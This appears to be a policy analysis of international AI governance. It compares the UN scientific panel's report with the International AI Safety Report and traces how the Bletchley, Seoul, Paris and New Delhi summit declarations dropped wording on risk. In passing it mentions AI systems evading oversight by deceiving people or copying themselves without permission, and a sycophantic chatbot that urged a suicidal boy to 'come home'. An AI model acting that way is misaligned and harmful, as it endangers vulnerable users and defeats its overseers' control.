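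The dilemma also affects which risks get priority. Evidence of present harm accumulates as people report fraud or abuse, whereas the clearest evidence of a catastrophic risk would come only after the catastrophe had happened. A government that demands the same standard of proof for both will always put present harms first. If it accepts weaker proof whenever the possible damage is enormous, it needs some way to rule out frightening but baseless claims.

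### Is the UN panel independent, and is it too easy on companies?

Some critics doubt the UN panel's independence. Tanner and colleagues cite "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence", an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors that appeared a week after the report.

The report gives some grounds for doubt. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says some of the members come from private companies and governments, but the report lists only their names and nationalities. A senior UN official coordinates the secretariat, and nine staff members from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, and calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option". It may be right, but UN staff helped to produce a report that recommends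 more work for the UN.

The best reply is that every such body needs staff and money, and the UN panel discloses where it gets them. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for much of the work. The people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. The Safety Report has similar ties. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat, and AI companies review its drafts. It reduces the problem by marking references from AI companies with an asterisk. The UN panel could do the same and also publish its members' employers and financial interests next to their names.

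The panel also had little time. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the main text the figure covers only the United States and the comparison is with 1940. These slips do little harm to the argument, but outside reviewers might have caught them.

Another complaint is that the United Nations panel wrote too little about corporate responsibility and concentration in the AI industry. The part about concentration is hard to defend, because the panel gave the subject a whole section. It reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that single firms hold at least 80% of the market at several steps in the supply chain. It warns that this power could weaken democracy and let companies capture their regulators.

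The complaint about responsibility is stronger. The panel names Anthropic and Mozilla when it describes how AI finds flaws in software, but it does not name the company behind the chatbot in its account of the boy's death. It calls sycophancy an "industry-wide challenge", which is true but spreads the blame across the industry. One defence is that courts were still considering such cases, and scientists should not assign liability before a judge does. The panel could still have compared how often different companies' products respond badly to suicidal users. It cites research that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, but gives no breakdown by company.

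The panel also does not always keep its promise to avoid prescribing policy. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed. Critics who want companies treated more strictly should welcome these statements, but a government that opposes regulation could cite them as evidence that the panel has exceeded its mandate.

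### Should the experts have ranked the risks?

Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence. Ranking the risks would create the same problem. If the panel put loss of control first, governments that care most about access could call it a project of rich countries. If it put access first, those who fear catastrophe could accuse it of following the General Assembly majority. Governments would then have more reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

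Science alone also cannot rank the risks, because researchers cannot determine how much a small chance of extinction should count against a certainty of fraud. Bengio and colleagues list prioritising among the risks as a challenge for policymakers, who should make that decision in a democracy. A single ranking would not suit every country either. The UN panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, so safeguards designed elsewhere may not work against it.

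Refusing to rank risks probably helped keep the members together. Even the United States took part in the Geneva dialogue, at working level. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe welcomed the panel's role in extending the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. They also saw the two reports as converging on a common set of risks. This convergence is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio led or co-led both reports, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly.

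The launch was less restrained. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said "the science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In a press release, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, called the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" too high (United Nations, 2026). It is appropriate for Guterres, as a politician, to urge action. But Ressa's judgement goes further than the text her colleagues had agreed, and busy ministers are more likely to read the press release than the disclaimer.

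Governments need to know how likely experts think each danger is, how far they disagree, and why, even if the reports don't rank the dangers. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues explain why experts disagree but give no figures for the likelihood or the extent of the disagreement, and the UN panel provides neither the reasons nor the figures. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for ten specialists in AI control or ten investigators of online fraud would probably learn nothing new, because the reports show only that both problems are serious.

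The UN panel could fill this gap in its first full report, due in 2027, without ranking the risks. It could define a precise outcome, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control by 2035 and causing at least 1,000 deaths. Members and outside specialists would privately estimate the probability of that outcome, and the panel would publish the full range of estimates with their reasons.

One good objection to this is that the General Assembly chose the forty members for their range of fields and regions, and an expert on children's rights may have no useful estimate of how an AI agent will behave. The panel could therefore report the specialists' answers separately. Another is that some members may think any number would be a guess. They should be able to say so and have the panel count their answers.

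## What did the four summit declarations say about risk?

The two AI reports do not rank the dangers. Diplomats can't avoid ranking them as easily, because a summit declaration is only two or three pages long and anything they add about one danger leaves less room for the others. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and not at all in the New Delhi one. The Seoul declaration is the last of the four to mention catastrophic dangers. The Paris declaration adds several present harms and drops others, and the New Delhi declaration mentions almost none.

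### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration covers everyday risks first, in about 105 words. Governments listed bias, fairness, privacy and human rights among the matters needing attention, noted the danger of deceptive content, and called all of these issues critically important. The next paragraph, on frontier AI, is about 180 words long. It covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments affirmed that dealing with everyday risks was urgent, but called a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent".

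The tasks the countries set themselves also concerned frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, develop policies that could differ by country, and support an international research network. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. On bias and privacy, they mostly welcomed existing work elsewhere. The text on the UK government's website does not mention job losses, market power or AI's own energy use. It mentions employment only as an area where AI is already used, and climate only as a problem AI might help solve.

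In Seoul, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and named hardly any specific dangers. Their ministers were much more precise the next day. They described two severe risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley, though they never used the word "catastrophic". The first was a model that helps a non-state group make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

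The ministers' statement, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has thirteen paragraphs on the three goals, six of them about safety. Ministers accepted that governments should set up frameworks for managing frontier risks, promote outside testing and help decide when a risk becomes severe. They were vaguer about present harms. They listed privacy and accountability as principles and encouraged developers to consider their environmental footprint, but did not mention bias or disinformation.

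In Paris, governments listed six priorities, starting with wider access to AI. Others included avoiding market concentration, making AI sustainable and encouraging uses that improve work. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada uses the word "risk" once, for AI's risks to "information integrity", a diplomatic term that covers disinformation. Consumer protection, gender equality and intellectual property appear in a list of questions for "a global reflection". Governments did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias or privacy.

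The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but committed to no new work on frontier risks. Their practical measures were a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory for AI's energy use. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN panel and dialogue. A footnote in the version the Élysée gave the press limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits.

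Most of the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), concerns access to AI and its use in science, public services and the economy. Governments did not name any way in which AI harms people. They came closest when they recognised its growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They also wrote that workers would need new skills, but did not mention that AI might take their jobs.

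The 2026 declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" section is about 100 words long and identifies no threat. One phrase closely resembles the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was especially urgent. In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They did not explain what those aspects were, so the phrase could refer to a stolen password or a biological weapon.

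The New Delhi text also requires very little of governments. They "take note" of or "recognize" voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared collection of testing tools and good practices called the Trusted AI Commons. They promise to keep cooperating towards "concrete actions" but do not specify any. The ministry's list of endorsers now includes Colombia, which brings the total to 90 countries and two organisations.

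Some secondary accounts credit the declaration with more than it contains. Free Malaysia Today's news report *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) implies that the declaration discusses misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, none of which appear in the text. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) says the signatories committed to formally adopting frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border digital infrastructure, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

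### Counting the words

These counts include plurals and cover only the main text of each document, not titles, headings, lists of endorsers or the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration. Lengths are rounded to the nearest hundred words.

| Text | Length | Risk | Safe, safety | Security | Harm | Inclusive, inclusivity | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,100 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
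| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 700 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1,800 | 22 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "safe". The use of "risk" fell mostly after Seoul. The word makes up about one word in 60 of the Bletchley text and one in 80 of the Seoul ministers' statement, but almost disappears in Paris nine months later. Comparing Bletchley only with the Seoul leaders' declaration would make the change seem to have happened earlier than it did.

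Published counts can exaggerate the fall. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" for Bletchley, more than five times the number in the declaration, because the count covers several outcome documents. Abraham's figures for "safety" and "risk" at Paris and New Delhi match those for the declarations alone, so the comparison is between several documents from 2023 and one short text from each later summit.

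Even accurate word counts are a crude measure of what governments cared about. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley declaration refers to food. The Seoul ministers used "safe" or "safety" 25 times, once in the phrase "social safety nets", and never wrote "harm", although they described biological weapons. The New Delhi text doesn't contain "inclusive", but its first sentence is about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity.

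### Why might a word disappear?

A wider agenda may explain why the word "risk" became rarer. The New Delhi declaration covered seven subjects in fewer words than the Bletchley declaration, so each subject got less space. But the wider agenda doesn't explain why the word disappeared, since 900 words leave room for at least one sentence about risk.

Safety work may also have moved elsewhere. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that cooperation on safety continued outside the declaration. Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute still convened an international network of such institutes, and the OECD ran a system for developers to report on their safety practices. A government that relies on these efforts may see no need to repeat their content at every summit.

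But diplomats who rely on another forum usually mention it, as they did in Paris. The New Delhi declaration notes only that other initiatives exist, without referring to the earlier summits or the Safety Report. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it "particularly striking" that governments also left out the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI, which was due to begin five months later.

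A third possibility is that a government objected to the word, or that the host expected one to. According to Abraham, one of the working groups that prepared the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and had co-chairs from India, Brazil and Japan. The corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", as it already was in the draft that the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 10 February. Somebody evidently preferred "secure", but we can't tell from the change who did or why. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names by then, so a host hoping for their signatures had some reason to avoid the word.

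Leaders were more open about the subject in their speeches. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reported that Narendra Modi and Emmanuel Macron both called for safety at the same meeting. A speech commits only the speaker, while every endorser has to accept a declaration's wording, so the missing word is better evidence of what 90 governments would sign than of what any one of them believed.

### A retreat from danger?

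Some observers think governments stopped facing up to the dangers. CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, argues that governments treated AI as a hazard to contain at Bletchley and more as an economic asset to win in New Delhi. It notes that the New Delhi text creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, while companies are deploying AI rapidly. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, sees the summit as the logical conclusion of a shift from safety and regulation towards innovation.

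Campaigners on both catastrophic and present harms wanted more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told the news agency AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential", but that countries should build on them with binding laws. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present harms, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American endorsement as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

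The timing supports this interpretation. Evidence of danger had grown since Bletchley, notably from the companies' 2025 tests for biological weapons risk. If the declarations had reflected that evidence, governments would have written more about these weapons in New Delhi than they had in Seoul.

Commitments declined less after Bletchley than a comparison of the declarations can suggest, because the Bletchley text contained few firm duties. Governments there promised mainly to study the risks, cooperate and develop national policies "as appropriate", and they did not bind themselves to test any models. The New Delhi wording did drop Bletchley's clear public description of the danger.

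### Or a correction of a narrow agenda?

Supporters of the later summits think the Bletchley agenda was the distorted one. Britain had invited fewer than thirty countries and asked them to concentrate on models that a handful of mostly American companies were developing. Governments that were not invited had no reason to treat the resulting priorities as neutral.

France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised a shift "from science fiction to reality". The hosts had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that people wanted a part in designing and governing AI rather than to be passive consumers of it. At the summit, the UN Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations.

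An analysis of the Paris summit on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, praises the summit for turning from "speculative long-term risks" to immediate problems such as jobs, and welcomes the language on consumer protection and market concentration. The praise is partly fair, because market concentration is a real danger that governments had not named at Bletchley or Seoul, and the jobs observatories were a practical step. But consumer protection gets only three words, in a list of topics for reflection. And not all of the risks dropped at Paris were speculative, since criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks.

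The case for the New Delhi summit's approach is mostly about access to AI. Brookings attributes the summit's focus to a widespread wish to benefit from AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. A country whose universities cannot afford computing time is already losing out, while an AI-assisted pandemic is only a possibility. DFRLab calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education a "useful corrective" to a debate focused on existential risk and corporate competition.

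But governments could add access to the agenda without dropping the original subject of danger. The Seoul ministerial statement covered both biological weapons and digital divides, and 27 countries supported it, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. It was twice as long as the New Delhi text, so it had more room for both subjects.

Several commentators who welcome the wider agenda are disappointed with what governments did with it. Research ICT Africa credits India with challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits, but complains that global safety discussions still ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. DFRLab says concrete mechanisms against bias, misuse of surveillance and job losses are missing. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's argument that even many of India's own priorities ended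 up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of strong political commitments.

Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that important people missed the summit because it coincided with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Judging by the texts, "correction" describes Paris much better than New Delhi. If New Delhi had been a correction in favour of people already suffering harm, its declaration would have described that harm.

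### Did present harms gain the space that catastrophe lost?

The Paris declaration dropped some of the risks named at Bletchley, including cyberattacks, dangerous biotechnology and loss of control, and added market concentration, effects on jobs and AI's energy use. It also dropped bias and privacy, so people worried about discrimination gained little from the change. Governments wrote about jobs more as an opportunity than as a danger, calling for AI that "positively shapes the future of work".

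The New Delhi declaration said less about both kinds of danger. It still mentioned the demand for energy and the need for new skills, but it left out market concentration, disinformation and human rights. The Bletchley and Paris declarations had each mentioned human rights three times. The New Delhi text focused instead on access and adoption. This was a victory for those who most fear being left without the technology, although they too obtained only voluntary frameworks.

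The differences between the declarations affect what officials can cite. Suppose a Kenyan official wants money for a team to investigate political deepfakes. Kenya endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, so she can point to their passages on deceptive content and information integrity, but nothing in the New Delhi declaration would help her. A colleague who wants cheaper computing for universities can cite New Delhi at length. Someone asking for safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons would have to use the earlier Seoul text.

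Governments can still cite the older texts they endorsed, because nobody withdrew them when the wording changed. But many newer participants never endorsed them. Of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, 27 backed the Bletchley declaration themselves, and another 21 belong to the EU, which also backed it. Of the remaining 42, only Mexico supported the Seoul ministers' statement. The other 41 have never endorsed a summit text that mentions biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

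## How is the wording weakened during negotiation?

A danger can be missing from a declaration because the host never put it in a draft, or because delegations later took it out. Only the drafts can show which happened, and few are public. Leaks and EU records let us follow the Paris text for about two months. For New Delhi, the public record starts on 10 February 2026, after the bargaining had ended.

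The simplest way to weaken a sentence is to change its verb. A government that "commits" to something breaks its word if it doesn't follow through, but one that "recognises" something accepts only that it exists or matters. In UN documents, "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Delegations can also keep the verb and add a qualifier such as "voluntary" or "where appropriate", which lets each government decide whether the sentence applies to it.

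Replacing "safety" with "security" or "trust" can also weaken a text, and the change is harder to spot. Safety concerns the harm a system might do, security usually means protecting it from attackers, and trust depends on what users believe. The chatbot that urged a 14-year-old boy to "come home" may have been secure, and he seems to have trusted it, so a commitment to security or trust might not have covered the danger to him.

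Delegations can also delete a sentence, or move it to an annex or a side document that fewer people will read.

### Three small objections

An invented example shows how these edits add up. A host proposes a sentence, and three delegations each object to one part of it.

| Objection | Sentence after the host's edit |
|---|---|
| None yet | We commit to publish the safety tests of all frontier models every year. |
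| A's parliament has not approved the cost | We recognise the importance of publishing the safety tests of all frontier models every year. |
| B fears that tests will reveal trade secrets | We recognise the importance of publishing, where appropriate, the safety tests of frontier models. |
| C thinks "safety" sounds like a call for regulation | We recognise the importance of sharing, where appropriate, information on trustworthy AI. |

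None of the three opposed publishing test results. A wanted to wait for a vote, B wanted to black out a few pages, and C disliked one word. They could all have signed this: "Once our parliaments have approved the funds, we will publish security tests of all frontier models every year, without trade secrets." That would have been the lowest common denominator, the strongest wording that the least willing participant would accept. The host's text was much weaker because it used stock phrases, which are quick to write and which most governments have accepted before.

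B's edit was unnecessary. Once governments only "recognise the importance" of publishing, none of them has to publish anything, so there is no obligation for "where appropriate" to limit.

### The Paris drafts

Two months before the Paris summit, Hersey (2024), who writes for the regulatory news service MLex, described a draft closing statement in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*. The draft expressed hope for an international consensus on a system for governing AI. Hersey also reported plans for a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and the network of AI safety institutes.

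After the summit, Hersey (2025) quoted an early draft, probably the same one, in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. In that draft, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, which included companies' promises about how they would handle dangerous models. In the adopted statement, governments only "note" those commitments. The adopted statement also omits the new forum and the network of safety institutes.

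Even the early wording was vague, since it did not say who would do the monitoring or by when. But a campaigner could have gone to New Delhi a year later and asked for the results, whereas a government that has only noted a promise has no obligation to report progress on it.

The wording had already been weakened by 30 January 2025, the date of a full draft reproduced in *Leaked*, an article by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. In that draft, governments only "note" the commitments, and neither the network nor the forum appears. If Hersey's two articles describe the same draft, the weakening happened between mid-December and the end of January.

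The text changed very little after that. The table compares the leaked draft with the version the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 7 February and the final text the Élysée gave the press on 11 February.

| Passage | 30 January | 7 February | 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| Scope | No limit stated | Civil uses of AI only | Civil uses of AI only |
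| Founders of the public-interest AI platform | Not named | Not named | Nine countries named |
| Dialogue with companies and civil society | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote: in line with an earlier UN summit |
| Work on AI governance | Governments "take notes of" discussions elsewhere | Governments "have worked towards a mapping" | Governments "take notes of" discussions elsewhere |
| Earlier safety commitments | "note" | "note" | "note" |

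The rest of the text is almost word for word the same, including the mistakes. Both versions say that governments "take notes of" discussions and plan to learn about jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories". These uncorrected errors suggest that nobody went over the text closely in the last two weeks. Transformer's copy has no footnotes, but they may have been lost when it was put online, so the limit to civil uses may be older than the table suggests.

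Only the sentence on governance became firmer and then weaker again. EU governments had apparently approved the firmer version before it was weakened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, after two extensions of the deadline. According to its cover note, the version sent out the next day differed only by "a minor update in the title". The EU therefore endorsed a text slightly different from the one its members had voted on.

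This change may have had an innocent reason. Only 29 states had taken part in the working group that did the mapping, so "we have worked" would have been untrue for many of the 58 countries that signed. The mapping was still mentioned publicly, in a separate statement by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

Footnotes can address an objection without weakening the main text. Italy voted for the statement but recorded that it might or might not join the public-interest AI platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". In the final text, a footnote names the platform's nine founding members, and Italy is not among them. The sentence about the platform stayed as strong as before, but the footnote made clear that it was not a promise by Italy. Whether Italy asked for the footnote is unknown.

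### Where did the safety work go?

The network of safety institutes had expected a place at the Paris summit. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, said the network's members planned to discuss a roadmap towards the summit at their first meeting, in November 2024. But *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the network, the scientific report and the companies' safety commitments under a separate "Trust in AI" track of the summit.

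The work continued outside the statement, but moving a subject elsewhere does not always weaken it. In Seoul, leaders put their plans for cooperation on safety science in an annex, which gave them room for detail and kept the plans attached to the declaration. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the two together. In Paris, by contrast, the 58 signatories praised the earlier summits but did not mention the institutes those summits had encouraged.

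The summit also gave these subjects a marginal place. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris.

### Who changed the words?

The drafts show what changed between December and February but not who asked for the changes. Several governments had the chance to request them, and some had a reason to.

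France drafted the text, so it could have dropped the monitoring sentence without any other country asking. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparation, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A host with that view had little reason to insist on keeping a sentence about safety commitments.

The United States changed governments during the negotiation. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reports that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting. That administration is unlikely to have made the deletion, since its own safety institute chaired the network. The Trump administration took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on the leaked draft. It had time to object, but the reports of its objections come from the days of the summit.

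The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU governments also discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and that the February version reflected their feedback. The Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents, lists comments from Austria dated 31 January but does not reproduce them. Austria may have asked for a stronger sentence on safety or only for a change in punctuation. China may have seen no reason to endorse the work of the network of safety institutes, since it is not a member.

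Other negotiations are better documented. When the UN reviewed the results of its World Summit on the Information Society in 2025, it published governments' proposed edits online. *Suggested Changes Proposed by Canada and Australia* shows what those two governments wanted, so a reader can compare it with the final text. Outside observers attend the climate panel's approval meetings, and at the one in Berlin they recorded that China suggested deleting the sentence about higher temperatures.

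Official minutes can be less helpful. The OECD's *GPAI Council Summary record 4 Dec 2024* (2025) covers a meeting at which the Global Partnership on AI settled its Belgrade Declaration. The chair noted that members were "not fully aligned" on including one reference, and all delegations then supported the text. That is more than the AI summits have published about their drafting, but the phrase does not identify who objected.

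Without such records, it is easy to blame the most visible opponent for every weak sentence. In Paris that opponent was the United States, but the dates only partly support blaming it.

### What the Americans and the British wanted

According to RUSI, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had set three conditions: the statement could not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

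If the report is right, France had already met the first condition, because the 30 January draft does not mention existential risk. France rejected the other two, since the final text still covers AI's energy use and the UN's work on AI.

By then, France would have found it awkward to give way. EU governments had approved the text four days earlier, and removing the UN from it would have meant asking them again. Some other signatories might also have left over the change. The United States may have stated its conditions privately in January, in which case France had more time to consider them and still refused.

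France left catastrophic risk out of the Paris text but kept what the Americans most disliked, and the United States refused to sign. So governments did not simply weaken the text until the least willing participant could accept it. Including the monitoring sentence as well might not have lost any more signatures.

Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. The government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but thought it too unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, including one on sustainability, a subject the Americans did not want in the main text.

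Many observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. But UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did.

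Britain's later endorsement of the New Delhi declaration adds to the doubt. In that declaration, governments mention only "potential security aspects" and do not discuss global governance. If the Paris text was too vague for Britain, this one should have been too. Ministers may have lowered their expectations of summits since Paris, or the American position may have mattered more there than they admitted.

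If the two governments' stated reasons were their real ones, cuts alone could not have satisfied both, because Britain wanted something added on security. France, as host, might have offered that and removed the language on diversity and the UN, but it would then have been negotiating a different statement a few days before publication.

Some other governments stayed out more quietly. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but a name can also be missing because a ministry did not reply in time. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia endorsed the New Delhi text a year after Paris.

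### New Delhi: an early settlement

Fewer documents from India's negotiation are public. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists an EU document of 15 January 2026, for a meeting a week later, about opening talks on the declaration. The earliest draft that appears to be public is the one the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February. Its cover note already calls it "revised", so outsiders cannot tell whether India's first draft mentioned risk.

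From then on, little more than spelling and grammar changed. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, still contains the misspelling "complimentarily", which is corrected in the final version from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

The wording contains signs of earlier bargaining. Governments "take note of" seven initiatives or documents, but say they are "committed" only once, to their "shared aspirations". They call the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and advice, "voluntary and non-binding". Like B's "where appropriate", the phrase rules out a duty that would not have existed anyway. Some delegation's lawyers may have asked for it to avoid setting a precedent, or the drafters may have added it everywhere to avoid an argument.

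Governments also qualify their praise for open-source AI and other accessible approaches with "where appropriate", which probably reflects a real disagreement. India and China favour open models, while some of the largest American companies sell access to closed ones. The phrase lets each government support openness as much as suits its industry.

The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration uses "Secure and Trusted AI". A delegation may have demanded the change, or India may have made it to avoid such a demand. When a host anticipates an objection and keeps the disputed word out of every draft, there is no evidence of a dispute.

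### One more day for signatures

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters there was "huge consensus" and he was only trying to "maximise the number" of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. He had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. He declined to give details of the text, and it was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon, as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported. India released it later that day with 88 endorsers.

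The declaration's substance had been fixed for at least eleven days, so it did not get weaker during the delay. Some governments may have needed more time to approve the text, as one delegation did in the negotiation of the Belgrade Declaration.

Secrecy may also have helped in New Delhi, because governments could sign without first defending the text at home. TIME found few details available beyond a sentence about sharing AI's benefits, quoted in an EU press release. The Paris draft, by contrast, had leaked, and critics attacked it before any government signed it. One called it a "wasted opportunity".

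### Why did the United States sign this time?

On the Friday of the delay, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the United States was on the list of endorsers.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The word "governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. Most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris was also gone:

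| Reported American objection | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The United Nations | Resolutions, scientific panel and dialogue | Not mentioned |
| Environmental impact | Sustainability as a priority, energy observatory | AI's demands on energy and natural resources |
| Inclusivity and diversity | Both named, "inclusive" also in the title | Neither word used |
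| Multilateralism | "Existing multilateral initiatives" | "International cooperation" |

Only the environment remained, framed as a matter of efficiency. Brookings interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The text closely matches that position, but this does not prove that American officials dictated it. India puts its own technological development first, so it had reasons to prefer a declaration that imposed no duties. It also knew that the United States had declined to sign the declaration at France's summit.

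Europeans could read the same text very differently. On the day Kratsios spoke, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's signature as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Both governments could keep their positions because the declaration left out the subject on which they disagreed.

Countries in New Delhi could also bargain over things other than wording. The United States and India issued a joint declaration that Friday, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips and minerals. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as a significant warming of relations after a quarrel over Russian oil. Having got both, American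 officials had little reason to embarrass their host over a text that required almost nothing of them.

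## Must a wider agreement be a weaker one?

The New Delhi declaration has more endorsers than any earlier summit text and commits them to less. This fits the economist Scott Barrett's 1994 prediction, recounted in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Breadth is the number of states that join an agreement, and depth is how much it requires of them.

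The earlier summits fit the prediction less well. The Seoul ministers' statement had almost as many supporters as the Bletchley declaration and described severe risks in more detail. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, yet it was still vague. So the number of signatories cannot fully explain weak wording.

### The least enthusiastic party

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the idea its best-known form in a 1980 book on fisheries. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", when all the significant parties must agree and they consider a measure only on its own merits, they will adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal later added that, in practice, a party has a veto only if the agreement cannot do without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect without the United States.

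Hovi and Sprinz point out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that much depends on what happens if talks fail. Underdal assumed that each country would then do as it liked. In many organisations, however, an existing rule stays in force until the members agree to change it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once the sanctions existed, any permanent member could stop the others from lifting them, so the decisive veto passed from the sceptics to the supporters.

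Each AI summit host writes a new declaration instead of amending the last one, so supporters of strong wording have never had the advantage of defending an existing text. A government that wanted to keep Seoul's paragraph on biological weapons had to win it again in Paris and New Delhi. If governments amended a standing text, opponents of the paragraph would have to persuade everyone else to delete it. They could still refuse to endorse the new version, but they would have to explain what they objected to.

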